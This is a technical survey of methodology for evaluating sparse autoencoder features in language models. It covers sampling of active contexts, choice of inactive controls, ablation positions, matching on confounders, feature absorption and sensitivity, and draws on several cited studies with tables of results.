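A window counts as active if any of its tokens exceeds 1 percent of the highest activation in the top windows. A language model writes a label from ten top and five weighted windows, with the active tokens marked. The model then receives the label and 14 other windows, unmarked and shuffled, and guesses which are active. The score is the share of correct guesses.

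Those 14 windows comprise two top, two weighted and ten random ones. For a rare feature, nearly all the random windows will be inactive. If all ten are inactive, a judge that answered "none" every time would score 10 out of 14, or 71 percent, and one that recognised only the two top windows would score 86 percent. A label that fits only the strongest activations can therefore still get a high score.

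*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes using the recipe with nearly opposite proportions: two top, ten weighted and two random windows for scoring. Answering "none" would then score about 14 percent, and answering "all" about 86 percent. This may be a slip in the write-up, since the paper also says its prompts follow the SAEBench defaults. If it isn't, scores from the two versions are not comparable, even though they have the same name.

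Paulo and colleagues tested how sampling affects the labels of more than 500 features. They gave a language model 40 activating excerpts for each feature and scored the resulting labels on 100 active and 100 inactive contexts, with ten active contexts from each decile. Labels based on top examples were concise and excluded inactive contexts well, but they often did not fit contexts with weaker activations. Labels from random samples covered more of the active contexts and had higher scores on average. Sampling by decile sometimes led to labels too broad to be useful, but its scores were very similar to those from random sampling. This makes sense because each decile contains a tenth of the activating contexts, so taking equal numbers from each gives a random sample with a guaranteed spread.

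The same choice directly affects behavioural comparisons. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 contexts, with a strength of 10 in 100 of them and 1 in the other 900. The model hedges in 80 percent of the strong contexts, 30 percent of the weak ones and 15 percent of the inactive ones.

| Sample of active contexts | Share that are strong | Hedging | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100% | 80% | 65 points |
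| Weighted by activation | 53% | 56% | 41 points |
| Random | 10% | 35% | 20 points |

All three numbers are correct for something. The formula for $\Delta$ in the first section averages over the active contexts as they occur in the corpus, and for that the answer is 20 points. Top contexts show what happens when the feature is near its maximum, which may be rare in practice. A weighted sample can be corrected by dividing each result $Y_j$ by the activation $a_j$ of its context:

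$$\hat{E}[Y \mid \text{active}] = \frac{\sum_j Y_j / a_j}{\sum_j 1 / a_j}$$

This brings the 56 percent back to 35. Reporting the effect for each decile is more informative still, because it shows whether the behaviour changes with activation strength. Another problem with top contexts is that they often share surface cues, such as a particular word or format, that have little to do with the concept.

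### Very dense and very rare features

Some features fire so often that comparing active and inactive contexts hardly makes sense. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines a dense feature as one active on more than 10 percent of tokens. By the formula above, such a feature would be active somewhere in about nine out of ten 21-token windows and in practically every 128-token text. With maximum pooling at a threshold of zero, almost no contexts are left for the inactive set.

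Sun and colleagues removed the directions of an autoencoder's dense features from the model's vectors and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense features, so the original ones had been representing something in the model. But what dense features represent is often a poor basis for sorting text. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, so their active and inactive sets would differ mostly in token position. Others track how uncertain the model is about the next token, or promote next tokens that begin with a certain letter.

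The most troublesome kind of dense feature seems to change meaning from text to text. Dense features often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. One such pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each feature and had a language model judge which feature's examples the output resembled. The result was inconclusive in 4 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71 percent when they came from other texts. No single label would fit an active set collected across many documents. The inactive set has a problem too, because the opposite feature may be on in contexts where the first is off. Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense features.

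Rare features can have too few active contexts. SAEBench searches 2 million tokens, so a feature that fires once in 50,000 tokens will fire about 40 times. The recipe uses 19 active windows for the label and its test, which leaves around 20 for measuring behaviour. With 20 contexts, the share that show the behaviour has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. The real uncertainty may be larger, since rare features can fire repeatedly in the same document. If all 20 contexts come from two documents, the effective sample size is closer to two than to 20.

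A larger corpus solves this problem if the researcher has enough compute to search it. Searching only for passages that match the label takes less compute, but it misses any firings the label doesn't describe, so the active set will tend to confirm the label.

### Measuring at the token where a feature fires hardest

For ablation, the researcher must also choose the active token at which to remove the feature and measure the change. This is usually the token where the feature is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this makes the test location depend on the autoencoder being tested. A matching feature from another autoencoder trained on the same model may be most active at a different token. If the two ablation effects then differ, the reason may be the token rather than the feature.

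Noël measures the effect of an ablation at token $p$ by comparing the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the edit:

$$\text{effect}_p = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{before}} \,\|\, P_{\text{after}}\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

The disagreement occurs in autoencoders that people already use. Noël took six Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer of the same model and matched features whose directions were similar. Matched features activated most strongly on the same token in only 30 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the pair of dictionaries. Even when their directions were nearly identical, the figure reached only about 60 percent.

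These dictionaries differ in several ways at once, so Noël also trained six new ones from the same random starting values, so that feature number $i$ can stand for the same thing in each. One used the standard settings. The others had a lower learning rate, half as many active features, a different order of training texts, or (in two cases) directions held close to their starting values. Noël did this for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B. Any two of the six dictionaries gave a feature the same top token in 13.9 percent of cases for Gemma 2 2B and 11.3 percent for Gemma 3 1B. On Gemma 2 2B, chance would give 3.5 percent, so the dictionaries agree much more often than chance but still disagree in most cases.

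On Gemma 2 2B, the agreement fell from 18.1 to 10.0 percent as the evaluation corpus grew sixteenfold, because a larger corpus contains more candidates for the maximum.

To see how much this matters for the measured effects, Noël splits them into parts. For feature $i$, dictionary $j$ and position $p$,

$$y_{ijp} = \mu + F_i + D_j + I_{ij} + e_{ijp}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $F_i$ is how far feature $i$ differs from it, and $D_j$ is the same for dictionary $j$. The interaction $I_{ij}$ is large when different features have big effects in different dictionaries. The rest, $e_{ijp}$, is variation between positions for one feature in one dictionary.

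Noël first measured each dictionary at its own top positions, as is usual, and then measured all six at shared positions where the feature was active in every dictionary. The share of variance from the interaction nearly vanished:

| Model | Features compared | Own top positions | Shared positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 93 | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

So most of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries came from measuring at different tokens. The 0.0 means the interaction was too small to detect, since the method sets negative estimates to zero. Noël's rule for picking shared positions favours tokens where all six dictionaries are strongly active. A second rule, designed to avoid that preference, again gave 0.0 percent for Gemma 2 2B but 6.3 percent for Gemma 3 1B, so about half of the reduction in the smaller model depends on the rule.

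Variation between positions of the same feature was much larger than any of this, making up 67.4 percent of the variance on Gemma 2 2B, against 16.9 percent for differences between features. These figures come from an earlier run on a quarter of the text, which Noël says the later results supersede, so their exact values are uncertain. But if they are even roughly right, one ablation per feature is a poor estimate of the feature's typical effect, even for a researcher who uses only one dictionary. A token's place in the text and the strength of the activation explained almost none of the variation, so there is no simple correction. It is better to average measurements from many active positions, chosen by a stated rule.

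Correcting for the size of the edit can reverse a result. Ablation changes the vector more when the feature is more active, and in Noël's data the typical change was about four times as large for the most frequent features as for the rarest. Noël compared the rarest tenth of a trained dictionary's features with similarly rare features of an untrained, random dictionary. The trained features had about two thirds of the effect of the random ones by the raw measure, but about 1.7 times the effect when it was divided by the size of the change. Both differences were statistically significant.

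Noël recommends the second measure for comparisons. It measures how sensitive the model is to the feature's direction, whereas the raw effect measures how much the feature's actual contribution mattered. Dividing may not completely remove the influence of size, because for small edits the divergence grows roughly with the square of the edit.

Special tokens can also distort results. The marker at the start of a text has an unusual vector that autoencoders often reconstruct badly. Including it lowered the explained variance of one Gemma Scope dictionary from 0.863 to −3.5. A negative value means the reconstruction is worse than predicting the average vector every time. Noël leaves such tokens out, as do Karvonen and colleagues.

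Noël acknowledges that both models belong to the Gemma family and that the results apply only to ablations whose effect is measured as a magnitude. The shared positions exist for only 55 percent of the features in one model and 35 percent in the other. The excluded features were less consistent in where they fired, so position probably affects them more. The new dictionaries were trained on 12 million tokens, compared with billions for Gemma Scope. The top tokens also differ in released dictionaries, but the fall in variance can't be confirmed there because that analysis needs dictionaries with shared starting values. Noël also withdrew five earlier claims during the project, including the conclusion that a feature's causal importance is not a property of the feature. That conclusion rested on measurements at each dictionary's own top tokens.

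## Choosing the inactive contexts, and how the choice changes the result

A feature's activation at a token depends only on the model's weights and the text up to that token, so the same context cannot have the feature both on and off. Unless a researcher intervenes inside the model, the active and inactive sets consist of different texts, or of different positions in a text, and the measured effect includes any other differences between them. The choice of inactive set determines which of those differences remain.

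### Random contexts

A random control takes the least work, because the researcher only has to draw random contexts from the corpus and keep those in which the feature is off. This controls only for what all the contexts share, such as the corpus and excerpt length. The comparison shows how the model's behaviour in the active contexts differs from its usual behaviour on that corpus, which is enough for someone looking for texts on which a model does something unusual.

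As an estimate of what the concept does, it can be far off. Take an invented feature with the label "drug side effects". The model hedges in 62 percent of the active contexts, and 80 percent of those contexts are questions. Of the random inactive contexts, only 10 percent are questions. The model hedges on 50 percent of the inactive questions and 10 percent of the inactive statements, which gives

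$$0.1 \times 50 + 0.9 \times 10 = 14 \text{ percent}$$

The raw effect is 62 − 14 = 48 points. But this model hedges on questions of all kinds, so part of the gap would exist even if side effects made no difference to its hedging. The bias inflates the effect here, but it would shrink it if side effects came up mainly in text that the model continues with little hedging, such as package leaflets.

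Random controls are especially uninformative for rare features. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features fire on less than 0.1 percent of the text, so random inactive contexts are very diverse and seldom contain the word the feature fires on. For Gao and colleagues' "don't stop" feature, for example, random controls cannot separate the effect of the phrase from that of the word "stop".

If the activation threshold is above zero, the inactive set includes contexts where the feature is weakly active, and any of these that contain the concept will shrink the measured effect. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed Llama 3.1 70B five contexts that all activated the same feature, four from one tenth of its activation range and one from another tenth, and asked it to pick the odd one out. When the four came from the strongest tenth and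 the odd one from the weakest, the model was right 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. When the four came from the weak end, it did no better than chance. Weakly active contexts are thus a mixture, and it is safer to leave them out of both sets or report them as a separate group.

A separate group can also reveal what an on-or-off comparison misses. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, made 80 artificial features, each with a correct label and a wrong one that swapped strong and medium activation. Scoring methods that only distinguish active from inactive contexts scored the correct label higher for at most 22 features, while a test that ranked contexts by activation strength did so for all 80.

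### Other positions in the same document

A researcher can instead compare each active token with tokens from the same document where the feature is off. The topic, author, language and format are then the same for both, so the researcher can see what changes where the feature fires. This works for behaviours that can be measured at every token, such as the probability of a certain next word, but not for a property of the whole answer, because the active and inactive tokens belong to the same text.

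The main bias pushes the measured difference between active and inactive contexts towards zero. After a mention of side effects, the model may go on hedging for several paragraphs in which the feature is off, so those positions count as inactive even though the concept still influences them. Using only positions before the first mention avoids this, but the model has less context there and predicts less accurately. Grammar can also affect the comparison. If the feature fires on the names of symptoms, most other positions hold verbs, articles and punctuation, which are followed by different kinds of words. Restricting the control set to nouns at similar depths in the text would help.

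EleutherAI used this kind of control to test labels in July 2024, in a method it calls fuzzing. From each tenth of a feature's activation range, it took five texts with the active tokens marked and two with marks on randomly chosen inactive tokens. A language model received the label and judged whether the marks were right. The model recognised almost none of the wrong marks. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the model and found this worrying, because random tokens should be easy to reject. The model may have accepted any passage that fitted the label, wherever the marks were. If so, the scores are more informative about which passages activate the feature than about which tokens do.

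### Similar texts

The researcher can also find a similar control in another document by searching by keyword, by topic or with embeddings, and keeping the texts that are closest to an active one but have the feature off. For the side-effects feature, these might be texts about doses or drug prices. Because they share roughly the same subject as the active texts, the comparison shows what the concept adds within that subject.

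The similarity measure determines which properties stay constant between the active and inactive contexts. An embedding search that starts from worried questions about a drug may return encyclopaedia entries about the same drug. The subject then matches, but the two sets still differ in their share of questions, the same difference that caused the problem with random controls. Such properties are worth checking directly after the search.

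Similar controls tend to bias the effect towards zero, because some of the closest texts will contain the concept even though the feature is inactive. This is probably more common the closer the match. A small effect against similar controls can therefore mean either that the concept matters little or that many of the controls contain it. Determining which requires reading the controls or having them annotated.

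### Contexts where a neighbouring feature fires

Researchers can also find near misses by taking contexts in which a neighbouring feature fires and the feature under study does not. Two features are neighbours if their decoder directions in the dictionary have a high cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. EleutherAI proposed this method because a large dictionary often splits a concept into several narrower features, so contexts for one almost fit the label of another.

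Such a control holds the broad concept fixed and isolates what is particular to one feature. Zhang and Wang describe two features for Pythia-160M, a small open model, with a cosine similarity of 0.76. One fires on "they" and the other on "he" and "she". Comparing their contexts is a good way to test whether the first feature is specific to the plural, but not whether third-person pronouns affect the model's behaviour, because both sets of contexts contain many of them.

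In another of their pairs, one feature fires in contexts with "the" and the other in contexts with possessives such as "whose", and the two features' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's vectors in 18 unfinished sentences, such as "The committee's primary", where neither feature was active. Both directions made "aim" more likely as the next word, raising its score before conversion to a probability by 0.56 and 0.61. If the features have similar effects in their natural contexts too, comparing those contexts will show almost no difference in the probability of "aim", even though each feature raises it.

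A neighbour can also fire in too many of the same places as the tested feature to provide a control. Zhang and Wang found that, among pairs of features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, about 30 percent fired in nearly the same places and about 22 percent in largely separate places. In the first group, there are few contexts in which only the neighbour is active, and these are probably untypical. Features with similar directions don't necessarily have similar meanings either. The rank correlation between the similarity of two features' directions and the similarity of their labels was 0.42.

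### Constructed edits

A researcher can write an inactive context instead of searching for one. A constructed control is an active text with one property changed, for example by replacing "does this drug cause nausea?" with "does this drug cost much?". Because the rest of the text stays the same, the comparison shows how changing that property affects the behaviour in that text. Pairing each active context with its own control also removes much of the chance variation between texts.

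It is hard to edit a text so that only one thing changes. An edit that removes the mention of side effects from a question also changes what the person wants to know, and the measured effect will include that change. An edit that leaves traces of the concept makes the measured effect too small. Edited text may also read oddly, and a model can respond to that. The sign of the bias therefore varies from edit to edit, unlike with similar texts.

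After editing, the researcher has to run the model again and check that the feature is off. Suppose deleting "nausea" turns off the feature in 60 of 100 texts. Keeping only those 60 limits the result to texts in which a single word conveyed the concept, and the model may hedge most in the other 40. The researcher should report the result for all 100 edits beside the result for the 60.

EleutherAI suggested automating such edits in two ways: replacing the activating words with synonyms that do not activate the feature, or letting a language model rewrite the words around them. It also warned that models are poor at writing text that almost contains a concept. (Rewrites that keep a surface cue while removing the concept have a different purpose, which is to find out whether the feature responds to the cue.)

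Researchers can also write contrasting texts from scratch. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI agents find the right feature for a concept, uses such texts for 20 concepts. Its controls for Portuguese include English texts that discuss Portuguese, which should activate a feature for Portuguese as a subject but not a feature for the language itself. The benchmark also includes neutral texts on unrelated topics, and it scores a feature by how well its activation separates texts with the concept from both kinds of control combined.

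Combining easy and hard controls can hide how poorly a feature separates the active texts from the hard ones. The AUROC against a mixed set is the average of the AUROCs against its parts, weighted by their sizes. A feature that scores 1.0 against neutral texts and 0.8 against confusable ones gets 0.9 if there are equal numbers of each. In Tan and colleagues' test, the best agent's features reached an average AUROC of about 0.965, compared with 0.995 for expert-picked features. Scores for the confusable texts alone would show how much of that near-perfect separation is due to the easy controls.

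### Matching on a known difference

If the researcher already knows which property differs, matching can remove that difference without a search for near-identical texts. The contexts go into groups, called strata, that share a value $x$ of the property, such as being a question. The researcher then subtracts the inactive average within each stratum, weighted by how common the stratum is among the active contexts:

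$$\Delta_{\text{matched}} = E[Y \mid \text{active}] - \sum_x P(x \mid \text{active})\; E[Y \mid \text{inactive}, x]$$

In the side-effects example, 80 percent of the active contexts are questions, so the inactive average becomes

$$0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 10 = 42 \text{ percent}$$

The matched effect is 62 − 42 = 20 points. The other 28 points of the raw effect came from the larger share of questions in the active set.

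The weights affect the answer if the concept has a larger effect in some strata than in others. Suppose the model hedges on 75 percent of the active questions and 10 percent of the active statements, which again gives 62 percent overall. The effect is then 25 points for questions and zero for statements. The average effect is 20 points with the weights of the active set, but 2.5 points with the weights of the random contexts, only 10 percent of which are questions. The 20-point average applies to the contexts where the feature fires, while the 2.5-point average would apply to a corpus in which side effects came up at the same rate in questions as in statements. The formula uses the active weights because most studies are about the contexts where the feature fires.

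Matching only works with overlap, meaning every stratum with active contexts also has inactive ones. If every active context were a question and every inactive one a statement, no reweighting could separate the effect of side effects from the effect of questions. More often, a stratum has some inactive contexts but relatively few, which makes the estimate noisy. A random sample of 1,000 inactive contexts contains about 100 questions, which get most of the weight after reweighting. The estimate's standard error then rises from about 1.1 points to about 4. Deliberately sampling 800 inactive questions and 200 statements reduces it to about 1.5, so it is better to choose the strata before drawing the controls.

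Matching on more properties removes more differences between the active and inactive sets, but it also splits the contexts into more strata. Ten yes-or-no properties make 1,024 combinations, many of which will contain active contexts and no inactive ones. Dropping those active contexts ensures that every remaining one has an inactive match, but the result then applies only to the contexts that remain.

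Zhang and Wang's work clearly illustrates this drawback, although they match features rather than contexts. They call a feature dominant if it makes up a large share of the total activation on an average input. They gave a language model each feature's label and asked it to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the feature. It got the whole ranking right less often for the most dominant quarter of features than for the rest. But dominant features also fire more often, which could explain the difference. To control for this, they paired dominant features with less dominant ones from the same dictionary that ranked similarly by firing rate, and dropped any feature without a partner.

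| Largest allowed difference in rank | Pairs kept | Remaining difference in firing rate (standard deviations) | Gap in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | 0.715 | −1.59 points (−2.30 to −0.89) |
| 20 percentile points | 86.2% | 0.165 | −2.00 points (−2.85 to −1.16) |
| 10 percentile points | 69.6% | 0.080 | −2.07 points (−3.07 to −1.07) |
| 5 percentile points | 55.2% | 0.034 | −2.45 points (−3.67 to −1.24) |

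Firing rate evidently does not explain the gap, which grew from 1.59 to 2.45 points under the strictest matching. But that matching dropped almost half of the dominant features and made the interval 1.7 times as wide as without matching. The gap may have grown because matching removed a bias, because the remaining features differ from the dropped ones, or by chance, since the intervals overlap widely. Matching contexts also drops some of them. The active contexts without a match are often the most typical ones for the concept, because nothing else in the corpus looks like them.

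Another error is to match on something that the concept itself changes. Suppose people ask questions about a drug because its side effects worry them. Side effects then lead to hedging partly by prompting questions. The matched effect of 20 points leaves that part out, so anyone who wants to measure the full difference that side effects make should not adjust for questions. Whether 20 or 48 points is closer to the truth depends on why the active contexts contain so many questions, which cannot be determined from the activations.

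Matching on properties of the model's answer is even worse. Hedging makes answers longer, so comparing only answers of equal length would remove some of the hedging that the comparison is meant to measure. Good properties to match on are fixed before the concept appears, such as the source of the text, its language, the number of preceding tokens and whether the document is a chat or an article.

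### Random and similar controls in label scores

The best evidence on how much the choice of control matters comes from tests in which a judge uses a feature's label to tell active contexts from inactive ones. EleutherAI says a good label has high recall, meaning it fits most texts that activate the feature, and high precision, meaning it fits few other texts. It argues that random controls are a weak test of precision.

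Random inactive contexts are a weak test of whether a label is too broad. Suppose the "don't stop" feature fires in one context out of 10,000, and the word "stop" occurs in one out of 1,000. The label "the word stop" then fits ten times as many contexts as it should. But a test with 20 random inactive contexts, the number that EleutherAI used, will contain no "stop" about 98 percent of the time, and the label will then get a perfect score.

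In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tested the same labels against both kinds of control. For 100 randomly chosen features in each of eight models, they collected up to 50 active contexts, up to 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 inactive ones in which a feature with a similar decoder direction fired. Two language models, Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B, wrote labels and judged each other's. The scores are AUROCs, so guessing gives 0.5.

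| Model | Qwen's labels, random controls | Qwen's labels, neighbour controls | Mistral's labels, random controls | Mistral's labels, neighbour controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
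| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

The neighbour controls lowered the score in all 16 comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.16. They also changed the order of the models. With Qwen's labels, Gemma-2-9B had the best score and was well ahead of GPT-2 when the controls were random, but the two were practically equal with neighbour controls. Much of Gemma's lead therefore came from telling the right kind of text from unrelated text, which is possible even with a broad label.

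The choice of control can determine whether a new method seems to work. Delisle and Tan studied models in which a few enormous values make a single direction account for most of the variation in the vectors. They removed that direction before training the autoencoder, and scored labels for the 100 features whose ablation does the most damage, with and without the removal. In the five models most affected by the problem, removing the direction improved scores against random controls by an average of 0.20 for Qwen's labels and 0.08 for Mistral's. Against neighbour controls, the average improvement was 0.14 for Qwen's labels and only 0.02 for Mistral's, with two of the five models slightly worse than before. The paper has other evidence for the method, but the evidence that it makes important features easier to label is much weaker with neighbour controls, which are the harder test.

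Neighbour controls can be easier than random ones. For the most important features of the ordinary Qwen-2.5-7B autoencoder, Mistral's labels scored 0.586 against random controls and 0.625 against neighbours. Delisle and Tan chose neighbours by decoder direction, which does not guarantee that the neighbours' texts resemble the original feature's texts.

People have trouble with similar controls too. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave three annotators a feature's label and two texts of similar meaning, one that strongly activated the feature and one that didn't activate it at all. Each annotator tried to pick the activating text for 50 features, so guessing would give 25 correct answers. They averaged 31 correct answers with Neuronpedia's standard labels, 37.3 with labels written by GPT-5, 40.7 with labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 43.7 with labels from the paper's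 new method. Chance alone moves one annotator's score by about 3.5, so the standard labels were not far above guessing. The study didn't repeat the human test with random texts or describe how the similar texts were found, so we can't tell how much the harder controls lowered the scores.

Paulo and Belrose tested features without using labels. They showed people four contexts that activated a feature and one that did not, and asked them to pick the odd one out. People were right 65 percent of the time across 56 features, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The inactive context had to activate some other feature, but 32 features are active at every token, so this requirement excludes almost no text. The inactive contexts were therefore close to random, and people would probably score below 65 percent if those contexts were similar to the active ones. The result supports the claim that many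 features respond to a recognisable kind of text, but it is weaker evidence that people can tell exactly where that kind of text ends.

Scores against random controls do at least differ between a trained autoencoder and one with random weights. Paulo and colleagues found a median label accuracy of 0.74 for the first and 0.54 for the second. But Heap and colleagues (2025) found that such scores barely differ between trained language models and models with random weights, when each has its own trained autoencoder. A likely reason is that even an untrained model's vectors differ from word to word. Its autoencoder can therefore learn features for single words, and the labels for those features will score well against random texts that lack the words. A good score against random controls is therefore little evidence that a feature captures something the language model learned.

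### Using features to adjust for differences between texts

Researchers must know which properties to match on, and a dictionary of features contains many candidates. Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, use features this way for questions where the text is a confounder, such as whether people share news articles less when they read on a phone. An article's topic may influence both which device people choose and whether they share it, so a fair comparison needs articles with similar content across devices.

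Their autoencoder reads text embeddings instead of a language model's internal activity, and has only 128 features, 32 of them active for each text. They classify each feature's value as inactive, weak or strong, and compare treated texts (in the example, the articles people read on a phone) with untreated ones only if the texts fall in the same category for every feature. In a second version, they first select features that help predict which texts are treated, adding more until the rest add no useful information, according to a statistical test.

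The method was tested on real texts with a simulated treatment and outcome, so the true effect was known to be 2. The subject of each text influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and the method had to remove that influence without access to the subject labels. Each simulation was repeated 100 times.

| Subject that distorts the comparison | Error without adjustment | Error, all features | Treated texts kept | Error, selected features | Treated texts kept |
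|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 0.153 | 0.036 | 0.29% | 0.031 | 15.25% |
| Religion | 0.087 | 0.006 | 0.40% | 0.039 | 81.56% |
| Computers, religion or other | 0.157 | 0.021 | 0.30% | 0.027 | 4.77% |
| Five subjects in EU law | 0.286 | 0.034 | 0.25% | 0.031 | 0.42% |

Matching on features removed more than half of the error in every case, and usually much more. But matching on all 128 discarded over 99 percent of the treated texts, because hardly any two texts match on so many features. In the computer example, this left a few dozen of more than 18,000 newsgroup posts. Matching on only selected features kept far more texts in the newsgroup data, but the confidence intervals contained the true effect in 65 percent of the computer simulations, down from 91 percent with all features. For the EU laws, where five subjects mattered at once, selecting features hardly improved overlap.

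An advantage of using features is that a researcher can read what the method adjusted for. In the religion simulations, the selected features included one for explicit Bible references. It would be a warning sign if the selected features had no plausible connection to the suspected problem. Selecting nearly every feature would also be a warning sign, because it suggests the dictionary is too small to represent the differences that matter. The method did this in the more complex simulations when Zhong and colleagues reduced the dictionary to 32 features.

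The method does not transfer directly to a comparison of active and inactive contexts. Zhong and colleagues assume that every text was complete before the treatment happened. When the treatment is a concept in the text, the text's other features may be consequences of the concept or narrower pieces of it. For example, adjusting for a feature that fires on "nausea" would remove part of what a "drug side effects" feature is supposed to mark. One way around this is to adjust only for features read at tokens before the concept first appears, and to read the same number of tokens in the inactive contexts. This protects against adjusting for the concept's consequences, but it misses any difference that appears only later in the text, including whether the sentence is a question.

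## When a feature stays silent although the concept is present

A feature can be off in a text that plainly contains its concept. Such texts often end up in the inactive set, because researchers fill it with contexts in which the feature is off and usually assume that the concept is absent from them. The model will probably behave in these texts much as it does in the active contexts, so the more of them the inactive set contains, the smaller the measured effect.

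### Absorption

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a dictionary with one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should fire on "lion". But training penalizes activations, and "lion" always starts with L, so the "lion" feature can also represent the first letter while the L feature stays silent.

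Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with L" and $v$ the direction for everything else about "lion". Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. The model's vector at "lion" then contains $u + v$, which the autoencoder can rebuild in two ways:

$$u + v = 1 \cdot u + 1 \cdot v \qquad \text{or} \qquad u + v = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct the activation on "lion" exactly in two ways. It can use separate "lion" and "starts with L" features, with a total activation of 2, or a single "lion" feature whose direction includes "starts with L", with an activation of about 1.41. Training favours the second because it is sparser. The "starts with L" feature is then off on "lion" but still fires on "ladder", an effect called absorption.

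In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues produced feature absorption with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, a small autoencoder learned one clean feature for each. But when the second concept occurred only together with the first, the first concept's feature stopped firing wherever the second concept was present, and the direction of the second concept's feature became the sum of the two concepts' directions.

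The researchers also found a real case in Gemma 2 2B. A feature that fires on most tokens starting with S is off on "short", where a feature for variants of "short" fires instead. The "short" feature's direction is only about a fifth as similar to that of a "starts with S" probe as the S feature's is, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of the probe direction to the vector as the S feature does when it fires. Ablating the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature. The damage disappeared when the researchers left the part of the feature along the probe direction out of the ablation. So the model was still using the concept while the S feature was silent. In a spelling test, "short" would be in the inactive set, but the model would spell it as well as the active words.

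### Concepts split over several features

In another dictionary for the same model, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. Both features are accurate, but a researcher who labels the capital-letter feature "starts with L" will wrongly put every word that starts with a lowercase l into the inactive set.

To detect such a split from labelled examples, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on, and count a split whenever an added feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. In cases like the two L features, the rise was between 0.05 and 0.1. Splits are easier to handle than absorption because one or two extra features recover much of the concept, while absorption can involve a separate feature for each of many words.

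### Competition for a fixed number of places

In a TopK dictionary, a feature can go silent because other features scored higher. Huang, Jiang and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) by checking whether features active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. In GPT-2, the features whose scores were closest to the cutoff switched off 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for those farthest above it. One feature held the last of 128 places, with a score 0.022 above the cutoff, and fell to rank 155 when the sentence was paraphrased.

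The sensitivity of rare features fell as $k$ grew, from 0.645 with 32 places to 0.591 with 64 and 0.497 with 128. Extra places go to features with lower scores, and these scores lie close together. The share of texts with a gap of less than 0.01 between the last feature admitted and the first one rejected rose from 10 to 54 percent. Quadrupling the size of the dictionary made almost no difference to sensitivity.

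These figures may not carry over to ordinary use. Huang and colleagues trained the autoencoders on single tokens but tested sensitivity on the average vector of a whole text. Their "rare" features are active on 0.5 to 5 percent of vectors, which would be common in most dictionaries. When many features can be active at once, the cutoff is often below zero, and a feature is then silent because its own score is negative, regardless of the other features' scores.

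*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant in which features do not compete for a limited number of active places at test time. During training, all the vectors in a batch share one pool of places. After training, a feature is active if its own score exceeds a fixed threshold, regardless of the other features' scores.

### How often features miss texts like their own examples

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested thousands of features without labels. For each feature, they collected 15 activating excerpts in the same way as SAEBench. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten similar texts, and the feature's sensitivity was the share of these texts that activated it. In early trials they also included automatic labels in the prompt, but the texts then activated the features less often, apparently because many labels were too general.

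A feature might stay off because the generated text is a poor imitation of the feature's real examples. To test this, people compared 102 texts with those examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 percent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83 percent of those that had activated it. They rated all the texts written for unrelated features as weakly related or unrelated. Therefore, in most cases where a feature stayed off, it had failed to respond to a concept that was present.

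In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. Chance may explain some of the 82, since a feature with a true sensitivity of 80 percent fires on five or fewer of ten texts about 3 percent of the time, but it cannot plausibly explain the 23.

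Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. It also fell with size in all seven types of autoencoder that Tian and colleagues compared. At a fixed dictionary size, it rose with the number of active features, but Huang and colleagues found that it fell for rare features in TopK dictionaries. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies averaged over different features and differed in whether they tested tokens or whole-text averages.

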